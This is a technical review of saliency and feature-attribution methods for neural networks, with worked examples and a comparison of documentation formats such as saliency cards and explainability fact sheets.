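# Documenting the properties and failure modes of saliency methods

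## What saliency methods compute

A saliency method is a procedure that gives each input feature a score for its importance to a model's output. The feature may be a pixel in a photograph, a region of an image, a word piece in a sentence or a column in a table of loan applicants. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, which software usually draws as a heatmap over the input, bright where the scores are high. Researchers also call these procedures feature attribution methods. (Vision scientists use "saliency map" for a prediction of where people will look in a picture, which is a separate subject.)

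Saliency methods exist because a neural network's output comes without an explanation. The network computes its output through layers of arithmetic with a very large number of learned weights, and a person who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why the model flagged a particular X-ray. A saliency map is a summary small enough for a person to inspect. Developers use maps to check whether a model relies on something it should not. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also suggests that a doctor making a decision could see which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation and compensate for the model's weaknesses.

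### What goes in and what comes out

A saliency method takes a trained model *f*, one input *x* with features *x*₁ to *x*_d, and a single number from the model's output to explain. An image classifier produces one score per class, so the user has to pick a class, and the saliency map for "cat" may differ from the map for "dog" on the same photograph. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the user also has to choose between the raw score and the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

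A saliency method outputs a list of *d* scores, one per feature. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, it produces 10,000 scores from one prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that with *d* unknowns and one known value, infinitely many lists of scores fit. Each family of methods therefore adds its own rule for choosing one.

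### The main families

The plain gradient is the simplest rule. Close to any given input a network behaves roughly like a linear function, and Simonyan and colleagues took the size of that function's coefficients as the scores:

$$\phi_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The score is the rate at which the output changes when feature *i* changes by a tiny amount. Some versions keep the sign of this rate. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses.

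A gradient can misrepresent how much a feature contributes to the output, because it measures the rate of change at only one point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). Moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve has flattened by *x* = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. Scored by its gradient there, *x* gets a value close to zero even though it is the only feature and accounts for the entire output.

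Gradient times input multiplies the rate by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model without a constant term, this product is exactly the amount that feature *i* adds to the output. Practitioners already inspected coefficient times value when debugging linear models, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, so the extension to networks was natural. The method does not solve the flattening problem, because it still uses the gradient at a single point.

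Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, applies to convolutional networks. These process an image through layers of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. With *A*ᵏ for the *k*-th grid in a late layer and *Z* for the number of positions in it:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

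The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU function), so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. The map is also coarse, and Selvaraju and colleagues give its size as 14 by 14 cells for two older networks, VGG and AlexNet. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image, but the resulting smooth blob contains no detail finer than a cell.

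Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method measures each feature's contribution relative to a reference input, the baseline *x*′. For images, they proposed an all-black baseline.

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. On the flattening curve above, with a baseline of 0, the method returns the full 0.993. In practice it takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations. A different baseline can give different scores.

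Masking methods leave the inside of the model alone. The oldest, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output drops. RISE, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hides random combinations of regions instead. With *M* for a random mask and ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\mid M_i = 1\big]$$

RISE scores a pixel by averaging the model's output over all the masked copies of the image in which that pixel stays visible. Petsiuk and colleagues made the masks by enlarging small random grids, so that the masks hide soft patches rather than scattered specks. Enlarging the grids leaves some pixels partly hidden, so this description of the score is slightly approximate, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) observes. RISE needs only the model's outputs.

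LIME fits a second, simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define it as

$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *z* is an altered copy of the input, *z*′ lists which parts of the original it still contains, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. The scores are the coefficients of the weighted sum that best approximates the network on those copies. The parts are words in a text, which are kept or removed, or patches of similar pixels in an image, which are shown or greyed out. The choice of parts limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues concede, for example, that no combination of visible and grey patches explains a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

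Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee brought several attribution methods under this scheme in 2017 and named the result SHAP. It requires a value function *v*(*S*), a rule that says what the model's output counts as when only the features in the set *S* are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

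where *N* is the set of all features. The score is the average change in output when feature *i* joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. A table column cannot simply be missing from most models, so the value function has to fill the gap, perhaps with zero, perhaps with values from other applicants. Exact computation takes 2^d evaluations of *v*, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above 20 features. Software mostly estimates the values from samples, though a variant called TreeSHAP computes them exactly for models built from decision trees.

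### One prediction, two rankings

Take a model with two features, *f* = 3*a* + *b*, and the input *a* = 1, *b* = 4. The output is 7. Grad-CAM does not apply, since there is no convolutional layer. The other methods give these scores:

| Method | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 1 | *a* |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | *b* |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | *b* |
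| LIME, absent features set to 0, no complexity penalty | 3 | 4 | *b* |
| Shapley values, absent features set to 0 | 3 | 4 | *b* |
| RISE, each feature set to 0 half the time | 5 | 5.5 | *b* |

Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. A small change in *a* moves the output three times as much as the same change in *b*, but *b* contributes 4 of the 7 and *a* only 3. The RISE scores are average outputs rather than shares, so they do not add up to 7, and a third feature that *f* ignored would still score 3.5.

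Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the same point with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times investment A plus 10 times investment B. An investor who has put $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B will have $115,000. New money should go into B, which returns about ten times as much per dollar, but $105,000 of the total came from A. They argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know how much each input contributed to the output. That seems right for someone asking why the model produced an output, but less so for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change.

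One map cannot both show the gradient and give scores that add up to the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves this in general, and the small example shows why. The gradient of 3*a* + *b* is (3, 1) at every input, but scores that add up to the output must change when the output does. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats both the coefficients and the coefficients times the input as natural attributions for a linear model.

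### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model uses. Plausibility is how well a map agrees with what a human expert would point to, whether or not the model uses it. Sarpong and Commey credit Jacovi and Goldberg with separating the two in work on language models, where researchers often confused them.

A saliency map can be faithful to the model and still disagree with human annotations. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" partly because it shows a road. A faithful map highlights the road, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that this map would score lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car. A map that highlighted only the car would score perfectly, even though it omits the road's influence on the classification.

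An implausible map can also be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But the classifier very probably did rely on them, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

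A viewer can judge a saliency map's plausibility by eye, but judging its faithfulness takes experiments on the model. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge maps by inspection will favour methods that match their expectations over methods that track the network. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) argues that even "faithful" is too coarse a verdict, because a saliency method, as an abstraction of a model's behaviour, has to discard something, and methods commonly pass some tests of faithfulness and fail others.

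### Where people use the methods now

The older methods remain in everyday use for images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still teaches gradient maps and Grad-CAM, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, includes RISE. Sarpong and Commey consider SHAP the best fit for tabular data, such as credit records. For text classifiers, they list integrated gradients, LIME, and methods that build on attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each part of its input.

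A review of the literature up to April 2025 describes attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different text on different runs, gradients take a lot of computation at that scale, and researchers haven't settled whether to score word pieces, passages or whole documents. Methods published since then may have made progress on these problems.

Work on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, is more recent. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares several kinds of map on the open models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and produces maps from GPT-6-sol through its API. The paper's own method cuts the picture into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains the thing in question. Each cell's score is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and column. An 8 by 8 map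 takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion and several thousand for RISE.

Attention maps, occlusion and AnswerMap measure different things. An attention map records how the model routed information. Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary given the rest of the picture, and AnswerMap measures whether a strip is sufficient on its own. If a street name appears on two signs, covering either one may not change the model's output, so occlusion can give both signs low scores while AnswerMap can give both high scores.

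### What the heatmap leaves out

All of these numbers are displayed as the same kind of heatmap. The colour scale runs from low to high but does not show whether a high value means a steep slope, a large share of the output or a high average under masking. It also does not show the baseline, the value function, or whether the user explained a raw score or a probability.

Different computations can produce identical maps. In the two-feature example, integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 3) instead of (0, 0) gives the scores (3, 1), the same as the plain gradient. A viewer who sees *a* bright and *b* dim cannot tell from the map whether *a* has the steeper slope or whether the chosen baseline value for *b* was close to its present value. On real predictions, the choice of method often changes the ranking of features too.

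Facts that a heatmap doesn't show therefore have to be documented. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports a heatmap should report those assumptions with it. Some of the facts, such as the baseline, are specific to one map, while others apply to every map the method produces. Boggust and colleagues found no standard document for facts about the method, although models and datasets already had theirs. A radiologist or lawmaker who wanted to know how a method behaves had to find its original paper and every later evaluation of the method.

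## The documentation formats and what each asks for

Structured documentation for AI began with models and datasets. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 to record a model's intended use, performance across groups and known limitations. Datasheets, from Gebru and colleagues, record a dataset's origin, collection method and intended uses. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) sums up the shared principle that an AI system should come with structured documentation of its construction and behaviour.

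In practice, the evaluation and limitations sections of model cards are often missing or incomplete, according to a large-scale analysis cited in *MetaGAI* (2026). These sections matter most for a saliency method, because a heatmap doesn't show whether anyone has tested the method that produced it.

Five formats now cover explanation methods or the evidence about them. They have similar names but document different objects, which causes much of the confusion about what "documenting a saliency method" involves.

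### Explainability Fact Sheets

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) provides the broadest template. A sheet can describe any method for explaining a model, its data or its predictions. This includes methods that produce no saliency map, such as counterfactual explanations, which give a change to the input that would change the decision.

The template has 36 items in five groups:

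- Nine functional items cover what the method can explain, which models and feature types it works with, how much computation it takes and what it assumes.
- Ten operational items cover how people use it: the form of the explanation, its intended audience and purpose, and whether anyone may read it causally.
- Eleven usability items cover qualities that matter to the person receiving the explanation, such as brevity and whether it suggests something to do.
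- Four safety items cover leaks of information about the model or its training data, misuse, stability, and the reliability of the explanation where the model itself is unsure.
- Two validation items cover user studies and synthetic experiments.

Sokol and Flach collected these criteria from papers that introduced explanation methods and from papers, in computer science and the social sciences, that proposed criteria for good explanations. They then merged duplicates that appeared under different names. Some unexpected items, such as chronology, come from the social sciences. If a loan applicant has three open loans and could qualify by paying off any one of them, the applicant will find the most recent loan the most natural reason for a refusal.

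Anyone who knows a method well can fill in its sheet, even years after the method's release, though Sokol and Flach think the method's designers and the engineers who implement it are best placed to do so. Sokol and Flach ask whoever fills in the sheet to mark which entries describe the algorithm in theory and which describe a particular implementation.

Their completed sheet for LIME includes two facts about the official software that a sheet written from LIME's formula alone would miss. For tabular data, the software sorts each column into bins, such as ages 15 to 18, and builds LIME's altered copies of the input by sampling bins. This spreads the copies across much of the dataset, so LIME relies on the extra weight it gives close copies to compensate. The model takes an actual age as input, so the software then draws a random value from inside the bin, which adds randomness that the formula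 doesn't contain.

The same sheet shows the drawbacks of such a broad template. The entries for chronology, novelty and coherence with the user's prior knowledge record only that LIME does not take them into account. Under soundness, which is how closely an explanation tracks the model, Sokol and Flach list three errors to measure, one near the input, one near the closest decision boundary and one over the whole dataset, but they give no measured values. The template also has no item for the baseline or the value function, which would have to go under caveats and assumptions.

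In a Fact Sheet, "completeness" means how far an explanation generalises to similar cases, not whether its scores add up to a difference in output.

### Saliency cards

Boggust and colleagues document only saliency methods. They drew their ten attributes from 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations of those methods. A method's developer would write the first card, and other researchers would add results as new evaluations appear. A public repository holds the template and cards for existing methods.

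Five of the attributes describe the method's procedure:

- *Determinism* is whether repeated runs on the same model and input give the same map. RISE, LIME and sampled versions of SHAP can give different maps on different runs.
- *Hyperparameter dependence* is how many settings the user has to choose and how strongly they affect the map. With a black baseline, for example, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to a fracture that appears as a black line on an X-ray.
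- *Model agnosticism* is how little access to the model the method needs. Grad-CAM needs gradients and a convolutional layer, while LIME needs only outputs.
- *Computational efficiency* is how long a map takes to compute.
- *Semantic directness* is how easily the intended users can understand what a score represents. "The smallest set of pixels that lets the model keep its prediction" is easier to grasp than a Shapley value.

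Three describe how the map responds to changes:

- *Input sensitivity* is whether the map reflects the model's response to changes in the input. A change that alters the output should show up in the map, and a change that has no effect on the output should leave the map alone.
- *Label sensitivity* is whether the map responds to the label, for example when the user asks about "dog" instead of "cat".
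- *Model sensitivity* is whether the map responds to meaningful changes in the model's parameters.

The last two concern what a viewer perceives:

- *Minimality* is how few features receive a significant score. Plain gradients sometimes give almost every pixel a non-zero score.
- *Perceptual correspondence* is whether the apparent signal in the map matches the model's confidence. A map of a model that guesses at random should look random. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can fail here, because the dark areas of a photograph get scores near zero and the outline of the picture shows through even when the network has had no training.

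The boundaries between attributes involved some judgement. An earlier version of the framework had nine attributes, left out label sensitivity, and grouped semantic directness with the perceptual attributes. Of the 33 evaluations, 15 concern input sensitivity and 8 model sensitivity, but only 5 concern perceptual correspondence, 3 minimality and 2 label sensitivity. A blank on a card may therefore be due as much to a shortage of tests for that attribute as to neglect of the method.

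The evaluations listed under perceptual correspondence do not fit its definition very well either. Several measure plausibility, meaning whether the map overlaps with a region a person marked, rather than whether the map matches the model's confidence.

Boggust and colleagues sort published results into pass, fail and inconclusive, which they concede can be subjective. For example, if one method does better than another in an evaluation, a reader might pass only the better one or both. They therefore require a written summary with each verdict. A card describes a method in general, so it doesn't record the baseline used for a particular map. None of the ten attributes covers privacy, misuse or whether a map helps anyone do a task.

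### The scorecard from FDA staff

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by four staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposes a scorecard for the explanations that such devices display. It treats the explanation as part of a device, with a particular model, clinical task and reader. A heatmap for a model that detects a lesion serves a different purpose from one for a model that outlines the lesion pixel by pixel, so the scorecard should state the task. In practice the manufacturer would have to fill it in, since the measurements require the device's own model and suitable test images.

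The descriptive part has four sections: an overview of the method and its software, the context of use, limitations and recommendations (including known failure cases), and the design of the validation. The quantitative part has four criteria, which Lago and colleagues framed around the needs of clinicians rather than developers.

Consistency is how similar the maps stay under small changes to the input, such as noise or a patient's movement. Plausibility has the meaning given in the previous section, and fidelity is their word for faithfulness. Usefulness is whether the explanation is relevant and understandable enough to help clinicians do the task better or faster. They suggest several measurements for each criterion and let the evaluator choose. To measure fidelity, for instance, an evaluator might randomize the model's weights, remove features one at a time, or try the method on a transparent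 model such as a decision tree.

The order of the criteria saves money because evaluators can measure consistency, plausibility and fidelity on data they already have, while measuring usefulness takes clinicians' time. Lago and colleagues therefore want a method to pass the first three criteria before anyone runs a study with clinicians. They set no pass marks and leave evaluators to define and justify them for each application. They used synthetic mammograms to test two methods on the first three criteria, and offer the scorecard to start a discussion.

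### The reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey wrote their checklist for a researcher who has run a saliency method and is about to publish the result. The researcher fills it in to document that one study. The checklist's ten items form three blocks.

The block on the question covers the model, the exact output being explained, the definition of a feature, and the baseline. The item on features also covers whether the software took absolute values of the scores or clipped, smoothed or thresholded them before displaying them.

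In the method block, the researcher gives the value function (or, for masking methods, how the software draws altered copies), the path or sampling scheme, and the axioms (formal properties such as completeness) that the method satisfies. For the last item, approximation, the researcher reports the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error.

The evidence block should include at least one randomization test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. It also has an item for known failure modes that could apply to the case.

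These items come from a survey of 105 works, in which Sarpong and Commey trace common failures to five mathematical choices. For example, results that change with the baseline become a problem when a researcher doesn't state which baseline they used. The checklist has items for four of these choices: the value function, the baseline, the path and the way of altering inputs. It has none for the fifth, the rule some methods use to divide a score among the units of each layer as they work backwards through a network. A researcher who uses one of those methods would need to add an item for it.

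A report can be as short as one paragraph, as two worked examples show. The first describes SHAP on a credit-risk model with 14 columns and 1,000 reference records. It ends with a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect. The second describes integrated gradients, run with a blurred baseline and 200 steps, on an image classifier. It reports an integration error below 1% relative to a run with 2,000 steps.

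None of the ten items covers the software package and its version, although Sarpong and Commey note that an axiom may hold for a method's standard formula and fail in some implementations. No item covers who will read the map, either. Sarpong and Commey call the checklist a proposal, not a ratified community standard.

### The XAI Evaluation Card

All four formats above rely on test results, and the tests have their own assumptions. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) therefore proposes a card for the metric. Researchers who introduce a metric for explainable AI (XAI) would attach the card to their paper.

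The format for documenting a metric has twelve fields in four sections. The identity section gives the metric's name, the property it is meant to measure and its grounding level. The grounding level records whether the evidence comes from calculations alone, from ordinary users on simplified tasks or from domain experts in real use. The scope section covers the evaluation context and the assumptions. The validation section covers the implementation, the evidence that the metric works, known failure cases and gaming risk, which is how a method could score well without being better. The remaining section covers related metrics, what to do when they disagree, and limitations.

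Gipiškis and Kurasova chose the fields after reviewing eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025, which showed five recurring problems. Researchers introduced metrics without naming the property each one targeted, gave results without the context in which they held, rarely checked how stable a metric was, rarely discussed disagreements between metrics, and often released no code. One survey reported close to a hundred metrics, some of which shared a name but measured different things.

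The card does not require a particular metric or validation procedure, and researchers can mark a field as not applicable if they give a reason. To reduce the work, Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model could draft the factual fields and leave those that require judgement, such as gaming risk, to the researcher. Metrics already in wide use have no new paper to attach a card to, so someone else has to write the card, as Gipiškis and Kurasova did for the deletion test. The card does not settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

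### The fields side by side

A dash in the table means the format has no separate field for that topic. Entries for the XAI Evaluation Card are about the metric, not the saliency map.

| | Fact Sheet | Saliency card | FDA staff scorecard | Reporting checklist | XAI Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Any explanation method | A saliency method | An explanation in a medical device | A study that uses a method | A metric |
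| Who fills it in | Designers, engineers, volunteers | Method developers; others add results | Manufacturer, in practice | The study's researchers | The metric's developers |
| Size | 36 items | 10 attributes | 4 descriptive sections, 4 criteria | 10 items | 12 fields |
| Baseline, value function | Caveats and assumptions | Hyperparameter dependence | Limitations | One item each | Assumptions |
| Randomness | Explanation invariance | Determinism | — | Samples, seeds, variance | Validation evidence |
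| Computing cost | Computational complexity | Computational efficiency | — | Approximation | Validation evidence |
| Software | Theory and implementation marked separately | — | Overview | — | Implementation |
| Faithfulness | Soundness | Input, label and model sensitivity | Fidelity | Randomization test, faithfulness metric | Target property |
| Agreement with experts | Coherence | Some tests under perceptual correspondence | Plausibility | — | Target property |
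| Intended reader | Explanation audience | Semantic directness | Context of use | — | Grounding level |
| Help with a task | User studies | — | Usefulness | — | Grounding level |
| Privacy, misuse | Information leakage, explanation misuse | — | — | — | Gaming risk |

The same experiment can appear under different headings. Boggust and colleagues place the deletion test under input sensitivity, Lago and colleagues use it to measure fidelity, and Sarpong and Commey list it among faithfulness metrics. Anyone comparing a saliency card with a scorecard therefore has to check the test names as well as the field names.

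### What a combined standard would contain

No single format covers everything in the table. A combined standard could sort the fields into four levels by how often their contents change.

Facts about the method, which change only if someone redefines it, include what a score represents, what model access the method needs, which settings it has, which axioms it satisfies and whether it uses random sampling. Published test results also belong at this level, each with the model and data the testers used. Saliency cards already cover most of this information, and the checklist supplies the axioms.

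Default settings, departures from the published formula, approximations and running time are facts about the software, and they can change with each release. LIME's bins are another example. The existing formats cover this level least thoroughly, since only the Fact Sheet separates theory from implementation throughout.

Facts about a single study change with every analysis, and the reporting checklist covers them well: the output, the features, the baseline, the value function, the sampling, the display and the tests on that particular model. A study that cites a metric should point to the metric's card. For studies with human participants, *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) provides a card with ten questions, including whether the researchers registered the study in advance, who could take part, what participants earned and whom the researchers excluded from the analysis. The five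 formats hardly cover such details.

Facts about a deployment depend on who reads the map and what they do with it. These include the scorecard's context of use and usefulness, the Fact Sheet's items on privacy and misuse, and any pass marks with the reasons for them. All five formats lack one further item, a plain statement telling the person who receives an explanation what they can and cannot conclude from it.

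Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, make the provider responsible for that statement. Their example is a rejected loan applicant whom a bank advises to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). The card adds that the advice also holds for any larger sum, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also states that a change of job or in the number of dependants may alter the decision. The bank can work this out by examining its model, which the applicant cannot do. Günther and colleagues designed a second card for SHAP values in medical diagnosis. They describe their format as closely related to saliency cards, but wrote it for tabular data and readers without technical training.

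Some properties, such as randomness, need an entry at every level. The method's record would state that LIME samples at random, and the software's record would add the random draw inside each bin. The study's record would include the seed, the number of samples and how much the scores varied between runs. The deployment record would state whether a doctor sees one run or an average of many. Each record can cite the one above it, so a researcher who uses LIME with its default settings need not describe LIME again. Keeping the extra writing small is probably important, because people often leave parts of model cards empty.

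### Tests to pass or properties to trade off

The formats reflect a disagreement about what the results are for. Researchers who propose axioms have usually presented them as constraints that every saliency method should satisfy. Boggust and colleagues argue instead that every map leaves something out, so which omissions are acceptable should depend on the task. A dermatologist who studies a small area of a lesion may need the same map on every run. A developer without access to the model's internals may accept some random variation, because the methods that need only outputs mostly rely on sampling.

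Some of these conflicts are practical. None of the methods that Boggust and colleagues surveyed was both model-agnostic and computationally efficient, since model-agnostic methods typically run the model many times. Sokol and Flach likewise accept that no method can have all the properties on their list. Others are mathematical. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a criterion similar to faithfulness. A list of mandatory tests could therefore be impossible for any method to pass.

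Lago and colleagues take the opposite approach and set three hurdles before any study with clinicians. Günther and colleagues also regard one property, informativeness, as necessary. Speed and simplicity can't compensate if an explanation provides no information about the model's behaviour.

Trading away model sensitivity seems to go too far, even for a user who wants to compare inputs and not models. Boggust and colleagues suggest that such a user might still choose guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that blocks negative gradients as they pass back through the network. They describe it as sensitive to the input but not to the model. But if a method draws much the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the differences between its maps of two photographs come mostly from the photographs, and the user learns little about the model. Sarpong and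 Commey take a better approach by tying the requirement to the claim being made. They say that a method that barely responds to a model's parameters should not, on its own, support strong claims about that model's reasoning.

Plausibility, by contrast, works poorly as a pass/fail test. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image. They place plausibility before fidelity in their sequence, so a strict pass mark would discard a faithful map of this classifier before anyone measured its fidelity, even though a hospital would very much want to see that map. They also advise evaluating the two properties independently, which suits this case better. Consistency has a milder version of the problem, because a faithful map should change if noise in the image changes what the model relies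 on.

There is a strong case for requiring every saliency method to depend on the model to some degree, at least wherever someone uses the map as evidence about that model. The case for requiring minimality, speed or determinism is weak, because users clearly differ in whether they need them. The two camps disagree less about thresholds than they seem to, since Lago and colleagues also expect the trade-off to vary by task, with some applications putting consistency first and others fidelity, though they attach a number to it. The card has to state that number and the reason for it. Otherwise one manufacturer could pass its heatmaps with an average overlap of 0.3 and another with 0.7, and a hospital comparing the two devices would see only "passed" on both cards.

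## Assumptions, settings and costs to record

Most of these formats have a field for assumptions, but the name alone doesn't make clear what to write there. Seven choices can change a saliency map enough to mislead a reader who doesn't know about them: the output that the map explains, the unit that receives a score, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the value function, the rule for masking parts of the input, and the processing that turns scores into colours. The record should also include the method's access requirements and running time, since these often determine which methods people can use.

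### The output and the unit

A classifier's raw score and its probability can give different saliency maps for the same prediction. Suppose a photograph shows fur, which adds 2 to the raw scores for both "cat" and "dog". A map of the raw cat score gives the fur a high value. If cat and dog are the only classes, a map of the cat probability gives the fur zero, because the probability depends only on the difference between the raw scores. Both maps are correct, but if the record lists the output only as "cat", a reader can't tell whether fur has no influence or supports both animals equally.

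Two models can make identical decisions and get very different saliency maps. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *WOMBAT* with 14 networks whose weights they set by hand. Each network detects one small group of atoms in a molecule, so they knew which atoms a correct map should highlight. They built two versions of each network, which differ in the final step that combines the atoms' values into one output. One version takes the largest value, and the other uses a product-based formula that keeps the output at or below 1. Both versions classified millions of test molecules without an error.

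Integrated gradients, however, gave perfect rankings for only 1 of the 14 networks with the first version of the final step and for 11 with the second. A perfect ranking puts every relevant atom above every irrelevant one in every test molecule that contains the group. Matuszek and colleagues explain that taking a maximum interferes with how gradients pass back through the network. They don't claim that the problem occurs in other architectures. Still, the result is a good reason to record the exact function that the software differentiated, not just "the model's prediction".

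The unit being scored needs to be recorded just as precisely. Sarpong and Commey point out that scores for pixels, patches and words aren't comparable unless the researcher states how the smaller units make up the larger ones. Adding the smaller units' scores doesn't always give the larger unit's score. For example, if *f* = *abc*, with all three features at 1 and absent features set to 0, the output is 1 only when all three are present. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, and *a* and *b* together have 2/3. If the user instead treats *a* and *b* as a single unit, that unit gets 1/2, because the calculation divides the output between two equally necessary units.

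Several columns of a table may carry much the same information. For such cases, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) combines the Shapley values of dependent features into one score per group. XRAI, a method for images, sums the integrated gradients scores of the pixels in each region and divides by the region's area, so a small region can rank above a large one with a higher total. Anyone who reports an XRAI map should also say how the software divided the image into regions.

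### Slopes, baselines and paths

On the flattening curve from the first section, *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), the slope at *x* = 1 was only 0.034, a problem that researchers call saturation. Integrated gradients recovers the full contribution by adding up the slopes along the way:

$$\int_0^1 5e^{-5\alpha}\,d\alpha = 1 - e^{-5} \approx 0.993$$

Software can't evaluate this integral exactly for a real network, so it samples the gradient at a limited number of points. If it takes the gradient at the end of each step, the score for *x* depends heavily on the number of steps:

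| Steps | Score of *x* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.578 |
| 20 | 0.874 |
| 300 | 0.985 |

Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.991 with only 20 steps. The record should therefore include the number of steps and the sampling rule. Completeness provides a convenient check, because anyone can calculate the gap between the sum of the scores and the total they should add up to, without knowing the correct map. A small gap is necessary for accurate scores but doesn't guarantee them, since errors in different features can cancel.

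The baseline has a larger effect than the approximation does. For *f* = 3*a* + *b* at (1, 4), integrated gradients gives the scores (3, 4) from the baseline (0, 0), but (3, 0) from the baseline (0, 4). In the latter case *b* scores zero because it has the same value in the input and the baseline. A reader who didn't know the baseline might conclude that the model ignores *b*. (The black fracture line in the previous section scored zero for the same reason.)

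Common baselines include zeros, the average training input, a blurred copy of the image and a sample of training examples. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments by Sturmfels and colleagues in which most features' scores had opposite signs under a zero baseline and an average baseline. They fault researchers who present such a map as the only correct one as much as those who omit the baseline.

The record should give the reason for choosing a baseline as well as the baseline itself. A bank explaining a refusal could compare the applicant with the average applicant or with the average successful applicant, and the explanations might differ a lot. The model's output at the baseline is worth recording too. If a supposedly neutral grey image gets a 40% probability of pneumonia, a map for a prediction of 90% accounts for only the other 50 percentage points.

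Shapley values usually compare an input with a whole population, so changing the population can reverse the ranking of two features even when the model treats them identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. Suppose 90% of the population have *a* = 2 and 10% have *b* = 2. For someone with both features at 2, *a* gets a score of 0.1 and *b* gets 0.9. Janzing and colleagues find this sensible, because the value further from its average explains more of the person's departure from the average.

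LIME and Shapley values use different comparison groups. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how likely a driver is to crash. The Shapley values for one driver add up to the difference between that driver's prediction and the average prediction for all licensed drivers, whereas LIME compares the driver with similar drivers. If nearly all the similar drivers are also teenagers, a 19-year-old's age could get a large Shapley value but almost no weight in LIME.

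Even with a fixed baseline, the path can change how the method divides the total between features. For *f* = *ab*, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature 0.5. If the path raises *a* first, *f* stays at 0 until *b* starts to rise, so the scores are (0, 1). Raising *b* first gives (1, 0). All three pairs add up to 1, so they all pass the completeness check.

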